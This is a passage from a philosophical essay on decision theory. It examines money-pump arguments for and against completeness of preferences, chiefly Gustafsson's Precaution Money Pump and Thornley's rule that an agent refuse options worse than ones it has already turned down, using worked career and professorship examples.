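In the same exchange, Wentworth objected that an agent that is good at looking ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. He suspected that rules like Thornley's rely on small decision trees that model the world poorly. Thornley answered that an agent can estimate the probability of each offer and treat a move as a lottery over its possible outcomes. This approach turns many surprises into chance events, which raise their own difficulties, and it does not help with events the agent never considered.

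Thornley later came to doubt the assumption of advance knowledge when considering an agent that strictly prefers P to Q and Q to R but has a gap between P and R, so its strict preferences are not transitive. Offered P or R, the agent might take R, then pay a penny to exchange R for Q and another to exchange Q for P. It would end with P, two pennies poorer than if it had taken P at the start.

Thornley first replied that an agent with foresight would see that taking R leads to P minus two pennies, and would therefore choose P. But he added that he had become less convinced that it is reasonable to assume advance knowledge when predicting how advanced artificial agents will behave. He conceded that without this assumption the pump seems to work, and there may be reason to expect such agents to have transitive preferences.

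His concession concerns transitivity and leaves his case against completeness largely intact. An agent whose strict preferences are transitive would prefer P to R and so would not take R. The rule protects such an agent without foresight, as long as it can keep what it holds. The doubt matters more for agents that can lose their holdings without warning, because without foresight the rule may leave them no permitted option.

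## Money pumps designed to force payment from agents with incomplete preferences

An agent with preferential gaps can lose money in the Single-Souring Money Pump but is not forced to. Gustafsson's argument for completeness therefore has two parts. He first argues that rationality forbids the agent to swap A for B in that pump, because the swap could lead to that loss. He then constructs a longer series of offers, the Precaution Money Pump, in which an agent that is careful in this way has to pay for the career it already had.

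### Why a careful agent would refuse the first swap

The argument depends on a requirement that Gustafsson calls *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*. It applies when an agent can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and X−, a souring of X. If the agent knows this, prefers X to X−, and does not prefer Y to X−, it must take X now. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, X is A and Y is B. The agent prefers A to A− and does not prefer B to A−, so it must keep A.

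This is a strict requirement, because it forbids the swap to B even if the agent would then keep B and come to no harm. Gustafsson derives it from four premises:

- *Decision-Tree Separability*: whether an option is rational at a choice point depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach from there.
- *The Irrationality of Single Sourings*: if an agent could take X, knowingly moves on to a choice between X− and Y, and then picks X− although it prefers X, its two choices together violate a requirement of rationality.
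- *The Principle of Future-Choice Independence*: whether an option, preference or belief is rational at a choice point does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what the agent expects to choose.
- *The Principle of Rational Decomposition*: if a sequence of choices violates a requirement of rationality, and the agent's preferences and beliefs are not irrational, then at least one of the choices is irrational.

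The derivation asks what would be true of an agent that had swapped A for B if it then swapped B for A−.

1. Suppose the agent's preferences and beliefs are not irrational. A later swap would not change what they were, and by Future-Choice Independence it would not make them irrational either.
2. By the Irrationality of Single Sourings, the two swaps together would be irrational.
3. By Rational Decomposition, at least one of the swaps would then be irrational.
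4. The swap from B to A− would not be. The agent does not prefer B to A−, and by Decision-Tree Separability it makes no difference that A was once available.
5. The swap from A to B would therefore be the irrational one.
6. By Future-Choice Independence, whether that swap is irrational cannot depend on what the agent does next. So it is irrational even if the agent keeps B.

The Irrationality of Single Sourings is broader than the ban on paying for something one could have kept by refusing every offer. Under it, choosing A− would be irrational even if A were a new offer and B were what the agent got by refusing everything. Gustafsson needs the broader principle because one step of the Precaution Money Pump involves a worse version of a career the agent was offered but never held.

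Gustafsson defends Rational Decomposition by arguing that agents choose one step at a time, so if no single step were irrational, a ban on the whole sequence could never steer an agent away from completing it. Rabinowicz has proposed a counterexample, which the careers agent illustrates. Each swap seems defensible, since the weighting that favours love supports the first and the weighting that favours money supports the second. But making both swaps does not seem defensible, because A− scores lower than A under both weightings.

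Gustafsson replies that an agent that looks ahead would not judge the first swap by comparing only A and B. Rabinowicz then suggests a case in which the agent wrongly but confidently expects to keep B. Gustafsson again answers that the irrationality of the pair of choices would not guide the agent at either one.

Future-Choice Independence also rules out a view that Gustafsson defended in 2016. On that view, taking A− is not irrational, but it makes the earlier swap irrational. The swap would have been fine if the agent had kept B. He now rejects this view because it makes the rationality of a choice depend on later events.

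Stubbornness, treated as a requirement of rationality, is compatible with all of these premises except Decision-Tree Separability. Under this requirement, the swap from B to A− is irrational, so the irrational sequence contains an irrational choice, as Rational Decomposition requires. The swap from A to B is acceptable whatever follows, as Future-Choice Independence requires. But A must count against choosing A− even when the agent can no longer have A, which violates Decision-Tree Separability.

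Gustafsson's derivation applies even to an agent that is certain it will follow the rule and keep B, because the four premises assume nothing about what the agent expects to do. The certainty would help only if breaking the rule were irrational, as it is on the Conservative Approach to resolute choice, which again conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

An agent that follows stubbornness merely as a habit therefore violates Minimal Unidimensional Precaution when it swaps A for B, even though it will never take A− and so loses nothing. This may not matter to someone who only wants to avoid losses, but anyone who wants to show that incomplete preferences are *rational* has to reject at least one of the premises.

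### Paying to keep the same career

Suppose the agent has career A and knows that a recruiter will make it up to four offers, one at a time. Accepting any of them ends the dealings, and refusing all four leaves the agent in A at no cost. The offers come in this order:

1. A−: stay in A and pay a fee worth one point of money.
2. A−−: stay in A and pay a fee worth two points.
3. B: move to the unpaid career that the agent would love.
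4. B−: move to a slightly less lovable version of B.

This is the Precaution Money Pump with careers as the options. The agent reasons backwards from the final offer:

- **At the offer of B−**, the agent chooses between B− and A. B− wins by 5.4 to 4.0 when love counts for more, and A wins by 6.0 to 3.6 when money does. The agent has a preferential gap and might choose either.
- **At the offer of B**, it can take B or go on to the choice between A and B−. B− is a souring of B, and the agent does not prefer A to B−. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution therefore requires it to take B.
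- **At the offer of A−−**, refusing leads to B, so the choice is effectively between A−− and B. B wins by 6.0 to 3.2 under the first weighting, and A−− wins by 4.8 to 4.0 under the second. The agent might choose either.
- **At the offer of A−**, refusing leads to either A−− or B. A−− is a souring of A−, and the agent does not prefer B to A−−. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution therefore requires it to take A−.

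The agent pays the one-point fee and stays in A, though it knows it could have kept A without paying by refusing every offer. It pays because it predicts that caution would make it take B when B was offered, so it does not expect refusing the fee to leave it with A.

Gustafsson also offers a more general principle that gives the same result, *precautionary backward induction*. It compares the outcomes an agent could reach from each option without choosing irrationally later. Choosing X over Y is irrational if some outcome of X is worse than some outcome of Y and no outcome of Y is worse than any outcome of X. Refusing A− is therefore irrational, because it could lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and A− is not worse than either A−− or B. Gustafsson justifies the principle by arguing that a move with a possible downside and no possible upside is not worth making. He considers the argument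 from this principle slightly less conclusive than the derivation from the four premises.

The argument need not assume that the agent would choose rationally after an irrational choice, because Gustafsson shows that no refusal in the pump can be part of a fully rational course:

1. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse A−, A−− and B. It would then face the choice between A and B− as a rational agent and might choose either. But that makes it irrational to refuse B, which contradicts the supposition.
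2. Suppose it could rationally refuse A− and A−−. By the previous step, it would then have to take B. Refusing A− could therefore lead to A−− or B, which makes refusing A− irrational, another contradiction.
3. Suppose it could rationally refuse A−. By the previous step, it would then have to accept A−−. But it prefers A− to A−−, so refusing A− is irrational after all.

The agent must therefore accept A−. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) restrict backward induction in the same way. They assume that agents choose rationally only at choice points they can reach without choosing irrationally.

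The loss can be larger than one point. Gustafsson suggests adding rounds of offers before these, with higher fees in the earlier rounds, so that an agent who refuses everything in one round moves on to the next. The agent then pays a large sum at the start to avoid the whole series. This works only while its preferences stay insensitive to the fees. The careers agent prefers B to any career with no love and a money score of 6⅔ or less, so if the third offer in every round is B, the recruiter can extract just under 3⅓ of its ten points.

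If the argument succeeds, the agent must either prefer one of A and B or be indifferent between them. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one compares them, so on his account people need not already have an opinion about every pair of options. He likens the agent to a calculator, which has a procedure for adding any two numbers but does not store the sum of every pair.

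### The same offers to a stubborn agent

Suppose a stubborn agent has refused A−, A−− and B, and the recruiter now offers B−. The rule bars B− because the agent strictly prefers B to B−, so the agent keeps A.

When the recruiter offers B, the agent can foresee that refusing will leave it with A, not B−. It has a preferential gap between A and B, so it may choose either. The only reason to take B as a precaution was the risk of ending up with B−, which the rule removes.

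The rule also removes the danger that made the agent pay the smaller fee. An agent that has refused A− cannot then accept A−−, since it strictly prefers A− to A−−. Refusing A− therefore leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A−, and A is better, so precautionary backward induction now requires the agent to refuse to pay the fee. The agent in Gustafsson's version has to pay only because Gustafsson counts B− and A−− as choices it might rationally make.

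Even if the agent had to take B when the recruiter offers it, the pump would still fail. Refusing A− would then lead to B for certain, and the agent has a gap between A− and B, so it could refuse the fee without going against any preference.

The table compares what each version of the rule forbids, assuming that the agent has refused every earlier offer.

| Offer | Already turned down | Cautious agent without the rule | Barred on the outcome reading | Barred on the plan reading |
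|---|---|---|---|---|
| A− | Nothing | Must accept | Nothing | A− |
| A−− | A− | May accept | A−− | A−− |
| B | A−, A−− | Must accept | Nothing | Nothing |
| B− | A−, A−−, B | May accept | B− | B− |

On the outcome reading, the agent does not have to pay, but the rule allows it to, because it has not yet turned anything down when the recruiter offers A−. Suppose the agent is sure that it would take B if it refused the fee. It then sees a choice between A− and B, prefers neither, and may pay. If it pays, it ends up with a worse version of the career it had, although it could have kept A by walking away.

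An agent that only compared each offer with what it held would not make this mistake, because it prefers A to A−. A myopic agent with no rule at all would also avoid it and refuse both fees, although it might accept B− after turning down B. An agent that looks ahead is more willing to pay the fee, because it compares A− with B, the career it expects to have, rather than with A.

The plan reading also rules out voluntary payment. The agent starts with five plans, one for accepting each offer and one for refusing them all, which lead to A−, A−−, B, B− and A. It strictly prefers A to A− and A−−, and B to B−, so the rule bars the plans that lead to A−, A−− and B−. The agent may still keep A or move to B. It cannot justify paying the fee by predicting that it would otherwise take B, because it could also have planned to refuse all four offers.

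### Caution about a choice the agent controls

A simpler objection to Minimal Unidimensional Precaution is that an agent need not avoid a choice merely because it *could* choose badly there. If the agent controls what it does when the recruiter offers B−, it can refuse B now and B− later, and so keep A.

The objection has most force when the agent takes its preferential gaps seriously. Suppose it thinks there is a probability *p* that it would choose B− over A at the end, and that it scores a gamble by its average score under each weighting. Refusing B then has these scores:

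- 4.0 + 1.4*p* when love counts for more
- 6.0 − 2.4*p* when money counts for more

B scores 6.0 under the first weighting and 4.0 under the second. It always scores higher than the gamble under the first, but does so under the second only if *p* is greater than 5/6. So the agent strictly prefers B to the gamble only if it is very likely to make the bad choice. At *p* = ½, the gamble scores 4.7 and 4.8, so there is a preferential gap between it and B.

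Indifference would give a different result. If love and money each counted for 0.5, A and B would both score 5.0 and B− would score 4.5. Refusing B would be worth 5.0 − 0.5*p*, which is less than 5.0 if there is any chance of choosing B−. Even a small risk can break a tie, but an agent with a preferential gap has no tie to break. The intuition for caution may come from treating gaps as ties.

The same calculation applies to the fee. If an agent that refuses A− would then accept A−− with probability *q* and otherwise go on to B, refusing scores 6.0 − 2.8*q* when love counts for more and 4.0 + 0.8*q* when money counts for more. Accepting A− scores 3.6 and 5.4 respectively, so the agent strictly prefers to pay only if *q* is greater than 6/7.

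These numbers weaken the claim that refusing B has a possible downside and no upside. A is considerably better than B on one of the agent's own weightings, even though the agent does not prefer A overall. But they do not refute Gustafsson's derivation, which does not depend on probabilities. Its four premises imply that the agent must take B even if the chance of later choosing B− is one in a thousand. Someone who finds that unreasonable still has to say which premise is false.

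The objection also needs an account of why one later choice is harmless and another harmful. When the recruiter offers B−, the agent does not prefer A to B−, so taking B− is no worse than keeping A if the agent considers only the two careers still available. B− is a bad choice only because it is worse than B, which the agent has already refused. An agent that reliably avoids B− for this reason is following stubbornness or something close to it.

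The agent could avoid the harmful choices in other ways. Under status quo maintenance, it keeps A throughout, because none of the four offers is strictly better. It could also use one of its two weightings for the whole series, taking B if love counts for more and keeping A if money does. It would not pay under either weighting. The pump works only because the agent might choose B− as if love mattered more and A−− as if money did. But an agent that kept to one weighting would act as if its preferences were complete while the offers lasted, whereas a stubborn agent can leave the choice between A and B open until the recruiter offers B.

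### Pumps with other sequences of offers

Elga and Gustafsson cite the article *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* and the 2022 book as evidence that agents with incomplete preferences are vulnerable to money pumps. They say that agents with complete preferences are immune to the set-ups in both works.

On the plan reading, reordering the offers is not enough to make a stubborn agent pay, because the earlier proof covers every finite tree without surprises or chance events, provided the agent's strict preferences are transitive and don't change. A pump would have to break one of those conditions. Otherwise, a defender of completeness has to show that following the rule is itself irrational.

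The outcome reading removes the pressure to pay in the Precaution Money Pump because the recruiter offers B before B−, and A− before A−−. The agent could still choose a souring if the better option were on another branch, as in the Dual-Souring Money Pump, but that pump doesn't force the agent to do so.

*There are no coherence theorems* stresses that money-pump arguments, unlike theorems, need substantive assumptions that may be false. For the Precaution Money Pump, the assumption that matters most to a stubborn agent is Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson uses the Irrationality of Single Sourings, Future-Choice Independence and Rational Decomposition only to derive Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, and he points out that anyone who accepts that principle outright can do without them. He keeps Decision-Tree Separability even then, because the pump works only if an agent that has refused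 B may still rationally choose B−.

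## Whether a refused option can bear on a later choice

Suppose two people with the same preferences, including a gap between B and A−, both have career B, the unpaid one they love. A recruiter offers each of them A−. One of them gave up A to take B, while the other never had the chance to take A. Under stubbornness, the person who gave up A must refuse the offer, but the other may accept it. Decision-Tree Separability implies that whatever is rational for one is rational for the other, because both now have the same two careers to choose from.

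The main philosophical objection to the rule turns this conflict into an argument:

1. What is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there (Decision-Tree Separability).
2. An agent that has swapped A for B, and must now decide whether to swap B for A−, can reach only B and A−.
3. Choosing A− over B would not be irrational for an agent that had never refused A, because it has a preferential gap between them.
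4. So choosing A− is not irrational for an agent that has refused A.

If the argument is sound, rationality does not require anyone to follow the rule, although an agent might still choose to.

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice*, a paper about series of choices between options that are hard to compare, makes the conflict starker with a pair of cases. To put them in terms of careers, let B+ be a slightly more lovable version of B, at (11, 0). The agent has a gap between B+ and A, just as it has between A+ and B.

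| Earlier choice | Choice now | What stubbornness requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | A or B | Nothing |
| Took B and turned down A+ | Keep B or swap it for A | Keep B |
| Took A and turned down B+ | Keep A or swap it for B | Keep A |

The agent has the same preferences and chooses between A and B in every row, so nothing about the two careers could favour B in one row and A in another. If the rule is a requirement, the difference has to come from an option the agent can no longer have.

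### Sunk costs and the premises of the argument

Denying the third premise would not help a defender of incomplete preferences. Gustafsson's argument needs only that neither choice between options separated by a gap is rationally prohibited. On his definitions, each choice is neither permitted nor prohibited. If choosing A− over B were irrational for someone who had never heard of A, it is hard to see how choosing B over A− could be any better. An agent with a gap would then act irrationally whichever option it chose.

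The second premise can be challenged if an outcome's history counts as part of the outcome. An agent might care about what it has passed up, and so strictly prefer B to A−-after-turning-down-A while having a gap between B and A− itself. Its refusal of A− would then reflect an ordinary preference between two things it can still have, which is consistent with Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson calls this the Fine-Grained Approach and thinks such preferences are irrational. He treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other, since otherwise one could defend any series of choices by describing the outcomes in enough detail. He admits that this is a substantial restriction that a purely formal decision theory would not impose.

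Even if he is wrong about this, the Fine-Grained Approach does not protect the agent in the careers example. That agent cares only about love and money, so A− scores 3.6 and 5.4 however the agent came to be offered it. An agent that also disliked having passed up something better would have different preferences, and even if that agent were safe, this would not show that the original preferences are safe.

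Gustafsson supports the first premise by appealing to sunk costs, which are costs that no present choice can recover. Once the agent has swapped A for B, it can't get A back whether it keeps B or takes A−, so Gustafsson thinks only its preference between B and A− should guide its choice. *Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* makes the same point with an example from David Ramsey Steele, in which Hillary has paid for half a canal. If she would not bother to complete a natural channel as long as that half, the money she has spent is no reason to complete the canal. The stubborn agent has lost an opportunity rather than money, but the paper argues that a lost opportunity is just as irrelevant.

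The comparison with Hillary is imperfect, because Hillary does worse by finishing the canal than by abandoning it. A stubborn agent with transitive strict preferences, by contrast, never passes up anything it prefers to what it chooses. The options it has turned down affect its choice only when its preferences don't settle what to choose.

It is also unclear what exactly is sunk. The agent cannot get A back, but while it holds B it is not yet worse off by its own standards, because it does not prefer A to B. It will have made a bad exchange only if it goes on to take A−, which it can still avoid. Gustafsson could answer that the agent has no reason to care how its final career compares with one it can no longer have. But this answer is very close to Decision-Tree Separability itself, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that principle.

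*On Money-Pump Arguments*, a critical essay on Gustafsson's book, rejects Decision-Tree Separability because of *updatelessness*. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have been best to adopt at the start, even after learning which branch of the tree it is on. The usual illustration is a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will offer a lift only if the traveller is going to pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would not pay never gets the lift. Anyone who thinks paying is rational has to reject Decision-Tree Separability as a universal principle.

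This does not show that A bears on the choice between B and A−. The driver's decision depends on what the traveller is disposed to do later, whereas nobody in the careers example offers or withholds A based on such a prediction. The essay does fairly point out that Gustafsson's arguments against resolute choice rely on the same principle, so they cannot give it wholly independent support.

### Forward induction

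An agent could also make the choice the rule requires by using *forward induction*, which means deciding what to do now on the assumption that its past choices were rational. Suppose the agent has swapped A for B and can now swap B for A−. It reasons that swapping A for B in order to get A− would have been irrational, since it could have kept A. If the swap was rational, the agent must have made it to get B, so it keeps B.

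Gustafsson objects that this does not explain why the agent should care, at the second choice, whether its first choice was rational. Taking A− might make the earlier swap look foolish, but sparing that swap from criticism does not benefit the agent. He adds that an agent that ended up with A− should regret the first swap and not the second, because in the first it gave up A, which it prefers to A−, while in the second it gave up only B, which it does not prefer to A−.

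The argument from regret is weaker than it looks, because reversing either swap would have prevented the loss. The agent would have ended with A or B, and neither is worse than anything it could have had. Gustafsson blames the first swap, which gave up the better option, but one could equally blame the second, which turned a harmless exchange into a loss.

Stubbornness does not require past choices to have been rational. Suppose the agent gave up C, at (5, 5), for A−−, at (0, 8), by mistake, and someone unexpectedly offers it B. The agent cannot treat the earlier exchange as rational, so it cannot use forward induction to decide. Its preferences don't determine the choice either, because it has a gap between A−− and B. Under the rule, the agent still cannot keep A−−, which is worse than C, so it must take B. A stubborn agent is therefore not trying to justify its earlier choices, but it does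 let an option it no longer has affect its present choice, and Gustafsson's appeal to sunk costs applies directly to that.

### The Conservative Approach

In the comments on *There are no coherence theorems*, Gustafsson told Thornley that his policy was the Conservative Approach, a form of resolute choice that the book had already discussed. Under this approach, an agent follows its adopted plan unless it prefers to deviate. The agent never has to choose against a preference, so the approach avoids the most familiar complaint about resoluteness. Gustafsson accepts that the approach would block his argument for completeness if it were a requirement of rationality.

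Gustafsson argues that rationality does not require an agent to refuse anything worse than an option it has already turned down, using the last offer in the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the agent planned to refuse everything and keep A, has refused A−, A−− and B, and is now offered B−. The agent has a preferential gap between A and B−, so it did not choose its plan because it preferred A to B−. Presumably it ruled out a plan ending in B− only because another plan led to B, which is better. B is no longer available, so that reason no longer applies. Gustafsson concludes that taking B− now would not be irrational. It would make the earlier refusal of B look irrational, but the agent can no longer change that choice.

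The argument also counts against stubbornness, which bars B− because the agent refused B, even though B is no longer available. But stubbornness does not bind the agent to a plan, so a stubborn agent only has to explain why having refused a better option should matter, not why merely having made a plan should.

Most of Gustafsson's other objections to resolute choice apply only to particular interpretations of the rule:

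- **If refusing A gave the agent a new preference for B over A−**, the agent would avoid the loss by abandoning its gap. Gustafsson regards this as a concession that the gap was a defect. The rule as Thornley states it changes what the agent does and leaves its preferences alone.
- **If "barred" meant that the agent was unable to take A−**, the agent would be facing a different decision tree, in which the second swap was impossible. Gustafsson also thinks it implausible that adopting a plan removes an ability. A stubborn agent could take A− but does not.
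- **If the rule required a choice against a preference**, he would call that choice irrational. With transitive preferences this never happens, although it can when preferences run in a circle.

### A requirement or a permitted policy

Gustafsson notes that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only if the approach is a *requirement*. The same is true of stubbornness. If choosing A− is not irrational, it doesn't follow that keeping B is. An agent that always keeps B because it once gave up A therefore does not violate Decision-Tree Separability at the second choice.

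Thornley relies on this distinction in his reply to Gustafsson, who had objected that the agent has "no reason at that node" for ruling out A−. Thornley was willing to grant this, because he was asking whether advanced artificial agents will in fact have complete preferences, and so needed only the claim that such an agent *might* rule out A−. For that question, Decision-Tree Separability would be a prediction that an agent's dispositions to choose will not depend on options it can no longer reach. Thornley doubts this prediction because agents could have good reason to adopt his policy.

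A forum post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, takes Decision-Tree Separability to mean that agents have no memory, which conflates the two versions that Thornley separates. An agent can remember A without being required to take it into account. Gustafsson said that his objection did not depend on agents having poor memories.

He also objected that wanting to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, because an agent could avoid them by completing its preferences. This is correct, but it supports neither remedy over the other. To complete its preferences, the agent in the careers example would have to settle how much love is worth in money, or at least act as if it had, whereas following the policy requires it to remember what it refused. Someone who thinks the gap in the agent's preferences reflects real uncertainty has a reason to choose the policy.

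Gustafsson's derivation of Minimal Unidimensional Precaution implies that the first swap is irrational whatever policy the agent follows afterwards, and Thornley's distinction does not rebut that derivation. Anyone who defends preferential gaps as rational therefore has to claim more than that the policy is harmless. They could claim that two swaps can be irrational together even when neither is irrational alone, that a refused option can make a later choice irrational, or that the series of swaps is not irrational at all.

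### Norms on a series of choices

In *Choosing Well* (2023), Chrisoula Andreou defends norms that apply directly to a series of choices. According to Thoma's *Preferences* (2024), Andreou allows rational agents to have disorderly preferences but requires them to avoid foreseeably ending up with something plainly bad by their own standards. Besides preferences, Andreou recognises a second kind of attitude, which places an option in a category such as "great", "good" or "poor". She holds that, unless something unexpected happens, an agent should not let a series of choices leave it with an option from a lower category than it could have reached.

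In the careers example, this norm would rule out the long series of losses from (0, 10) to (0, 3) if the agent thought the first career good and the last one poor. It would not rule out a single loss from A to A− if the agent thought both were good. Under another of Andreou's principles, it is irrational to make a series of choices that leads to one option when another was the same except that it was better in one respect. This principle does rule out the loss from A to A−, because A− is A with less money.

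Stubbornness rules out more than this second principle does. If the agent has turned down C, stubbornness bars A−−, because C scores higher under both weightings. But A−− has more money and less love than C, so the two differ in more than one respect and the principle does not apply.

Thoma argues that a norm on series of choices can be stated in terms of preferences alone. She proposes, in developing the norm for cyclic preferences, that an agent should not foreseeably end a series with a *covered* option. An option X is covered if some available option Y is strictly preferred both to X and to everything that X is strictly preferred to. If strict preference is transitive, the second condition follows from the first, because Y ≻ X and X ≻ Z together imply Y ≻ Z. So for an agent whose preferences are transitive but have gaps, an option is covered whenever something better was available, and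 in trees without chance events Thoma's norm amounts to the plan reading of stubbornness.

If some norms of rationality apply to a series of choices as a whole, then refusing anything worse than an option already turned down can be a requirement and not just a useful habit. Brian Hedden defended the opposing view, *time-slice rationality*, in a 2015 book. On this view, every constraint of rationality applies to an agent at a single time, so no norm can condemn a series of choices as a whole.

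Gustafsson's position lies between these views. He does not question that there are requirements on series of choices, but he thinks that anyone who violates one must also violate some requirement at a particular moment. One way to meet this condition, for which he cites Tadros, is to forbid the choice that would complete the forbidden series. In the careers example, this makes it irrational to swap B for A− after giving up A, which contradicts Decision-Tree Separability.

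*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* presses anyone who accepts norms on series to say what an agent should do when the series is irrational but the next choice, considered alone, is not. Three answers are possible:

- **There is no overall answer.** Every choice completes many series, some short and one as long as the agent's life, so the agent could face a mass of verdicts with no way to reconcile them.
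- **The verdict on the single choice always wins.** The norm on series then makes no difference to what the agent should do.
- **The verdict on the series sometimes wins.** Past options then affect what is rational now, and the sunk-cost objection returns.

Someone who thinks rationality requires stubbornness has to give the third answer. The worry about the number of series is less serious for this rule than for norms on series in general. Looking further back can add refused options but never remove any, so it can only bar more. Two stretches of an agent's past could conflict only if together they barred every available option. An agent with foresight can avoid that in any finite tree without surprises or chance events. The sunk-cost objection remains, and the defender has to reply that an agent's past refusals can still determine whether an exchange is fair or a loss.

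### Deciding one thing at a time

Rabinowicz (2014) argues in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* that a logically and mathematically competent agent who prefers being better off can be exploited only if it is *disunified*, meaning that it decides separately on matters it could have decided together.

The clearest case involves bets made at the same time. Suppose someone gives Ann and Bob each a 40% chance of winning an election, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that one of them will win. They would pay $4 for a bet that returns $10 if Ann wins, and $4 for the same bet on Bob. They would also sell, for $7, a bet that pays $10 if either wins. With all three bets, they lose $1 whoever wins the election, because they pay $8, receive $7, and must hand over any $10 they win to the buyer of the third bet. Each bet looks fair by itself, but someone who considered the three together would see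 the loss and refuse the package.

Rabinowicz applies the same diagnosis to money pumps against cyclic preferences, where the offers come one after another. An agent with foresight can still leave each later decision until the offer arrives, so foresight alone does not unify an agent. A unified agent would make a single choice among whole courses of action. He concludes that arguments from exploitation support only the conditional advice to satisfy the constraint in question if you are going to decide things one at a time.

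He does not discuss gaps in preference, but the diagnosis fits them well. An agent that made a single choice among A, B and A− would never pick A−, because A is better. It can end up with A− only by deciding on the two swaps separately. On this view, completeness and stubbornness are both safeguards for agents that decide piecemeal. The stubborn agent still considers each offer separately, but it compares the result with what it refused before, which gives it the main benefit of deciding everything together.

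Rabinowicz thinks it is much harder to unify decisions over time than at a single moment, because people find it difficult to bind their future choices. He also warns against relying on earlier choices to influence later ones, because the influence could just as easily be harmful. Stubbornness is such an influence, but it works only in the agent's favour, as long as the agent can count on it. An agent that expects to forget what it gave up, or to ignore the rule when the offer comes, has a practical reason to be careful about the first swap.

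### Whether the agent needs a defence

*Seeming Incomparability and Rational Choice* reaches the opposite conclusion from Gustafsson's about agents that take both swaps. It begins with three principles that each seem plausible:

- A series of choices is less rational if the agent knows it will lead to something worse than another series would, provided that the other series has no such defect.
- One series is more rational than another only if some of the choices within them differ in rationality in a way that favours the first.
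- When only the value of the options matters, one choice is more rational than another only if some difference between the options *now available* favours it.

The choices between A and B in the earlier table show that these principles conflict. Someone who turned down A+ for B does better to keep B than to swap it for A, and someone who turned down B+ for A does better to keep A. The first choice is the same whether or not the agent later swaps, so by the second principle the difference must lie in the second choice. The third principle then implies both that something about A and B favours B and that something about them favours A.

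The paper gives up the first principle. It starts with a two-player game, then adapts it so that the players could be two parents who are choosing for their child and have the same preferences about what the child should have. One parent picks career A or B. The other either keeps that choice or switches to a worse version of the career the first parent turned down. If the first picks B and the second switches, the child gets A−, although the parents could have given the child A. Yet neither parent could have got a result they preferred by changing only their own choice, so the pair of choices is a *Nash equilibrium*. In a prisoner's dilemma, two rational players can likewise reach a result that is worse for both. The paper then replaces the parents with one person at two times, and argues that a person who ends up with A− in this way is no less rational than one who ends up with A or B.

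The analogy with the prisoner's dilemma is strained. Each prisoner gains by defecting whatever the other does, which is why an agreement to cooperate tends to fail, but the parents gain nothing by their parts in producing A−. They could agree that the second parent will never switch to something worse than what the first turned down, and neither would have a reason to break the agreement. A single person can make the same agreement with their later self by adopting stubbornness. If they neglect to do so, their loss looks more like the result of an oversight than a consequence of choosing rationally, though this does not prove that they are irrational.

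If the paper is right, incomplete preferences need no defence against this kind of loss. Gustafsson's argument for caution assumes that it is irrational to take both swaps, and without that assumption he cannot infer that the first swap is irrational. Incomplete preferences could then be rational even if Decision-Tree Separability is true. On the paper's view, an agent need not follow the rule, but it may use past options to choose between incomparable ones, much as it might toss a coin.

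This view has the drawback of permitting much larger losses. The agent that moves from (0, 10) to (0, 3) does not choose against a preference at any step, so the paper's reasoning implies that it is no less rational than an agent that stays at (0, 10). The paper describes such results as unfortunate and perhaps avoidable. An agent that knows all the offers before the first one arrives strictly prefers (0, 10) to (0, 3), so it has a good reason to adopt the rule even if no norm of rationality requires it to.

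## What the rule does when preferences run in a circle

An agent with preferential gaps can follow stubbornness without ever acting against a preference, as long as its strict preferences are transitive. The candidate who kept bribing the dean has cyclic preferences, so following the rule can require acting against one of them. In this section, A, B and C stand for the dean's contracts for the full, associate and assistant professorships.

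The candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A− is the full professorship minus a $10 fee, which is too small to affect how the candidate ranks the posts. The candidate therefore prefers A− to B, and C to A−.

### Stopping halfway round the circle

In the Standard Money Pump, Gustafsson's simplified version of the dean's original scheme, only the last swap costs money. The candidate starts with A, and the dean offers to swap it for C. If the candidate accepts, the dean offers to swap C for B, and then B for A−. The offers end if the candidate refuses one. A myopic candidate would accept all three and finish with A−.

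On the outcome reading of stubbornness, the candidate may take C because they have turned nothing down yet. A then goes into *T*, the set of options turned down. The rule now bars B, because the candidate prefers A to B, but it still allows C, which they prefer to A. The candidate therefore pays nothing, but keeps C and refuses B even though they prefer B to C.

Foresight alone would have led to the same refusal without going against any preference. The rule makes a difference if the dean plans to stop after offering B. It still bars B, although no fee is coming and B is not a soured version of anything the candidate gave up. The rule partly compensates for this by letting the candidate move to C and stay there, which they prefer to keeping A. Without the rule, a candidate with foresight would stay with A because they would see that C leads to B.

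Refusing B also puts B into *T*, so the candidate now holds a contract that is worse than one they have turned down. An agent with transitive preferences that follows the rule and can always keep what it holds never ends up here. This does no harm in the candidate's case because the dealings are over, but it would matter if the dean repeated the offer. Rabinowicz devised a pump in which the exploiter repeats any offer that the agent refuses, up to a total of three offers. The stubborn candidate accepts C, refuses B, and is then offered B again. The rule now bars B because it is worse than A, and C because it is worse than B, so the candidate has no permitted choice.

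One fix, suggested earlier for an agent whose employer closes, is to suspend the rule whenever it bars every option. The candidate would then follow their preference and take B, still without paying. But if the dean could make a fourth offer, A− for B, the candidate would accept that too and pay the fee.

### Refusing to pay in advance

In Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for the fee first, and a candidate with foresight pays it. The candidate holds A and is offered A− in exchange, then B, then C. The dealings end as soon as the candidate accepts an offer.

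| Offer | Already turned down | What the rule bars | What the stubborn candidate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A− | Nothing | Nothing | Refuses |
| B | A− | B, because A− is better | Refuses |
| C | A−, B | C, because B is better | Refuses and keeps A |

The candidate again reasons backwards. At the last offer they prefer C to A, but the rule bars C, so they will keep A. Refusing B therefore leads to A, which they prefer to B. Refusing to pay the fee also leads to A, which they prefer to A−, so they have no reason to pay, even though the rule does not forbid it.

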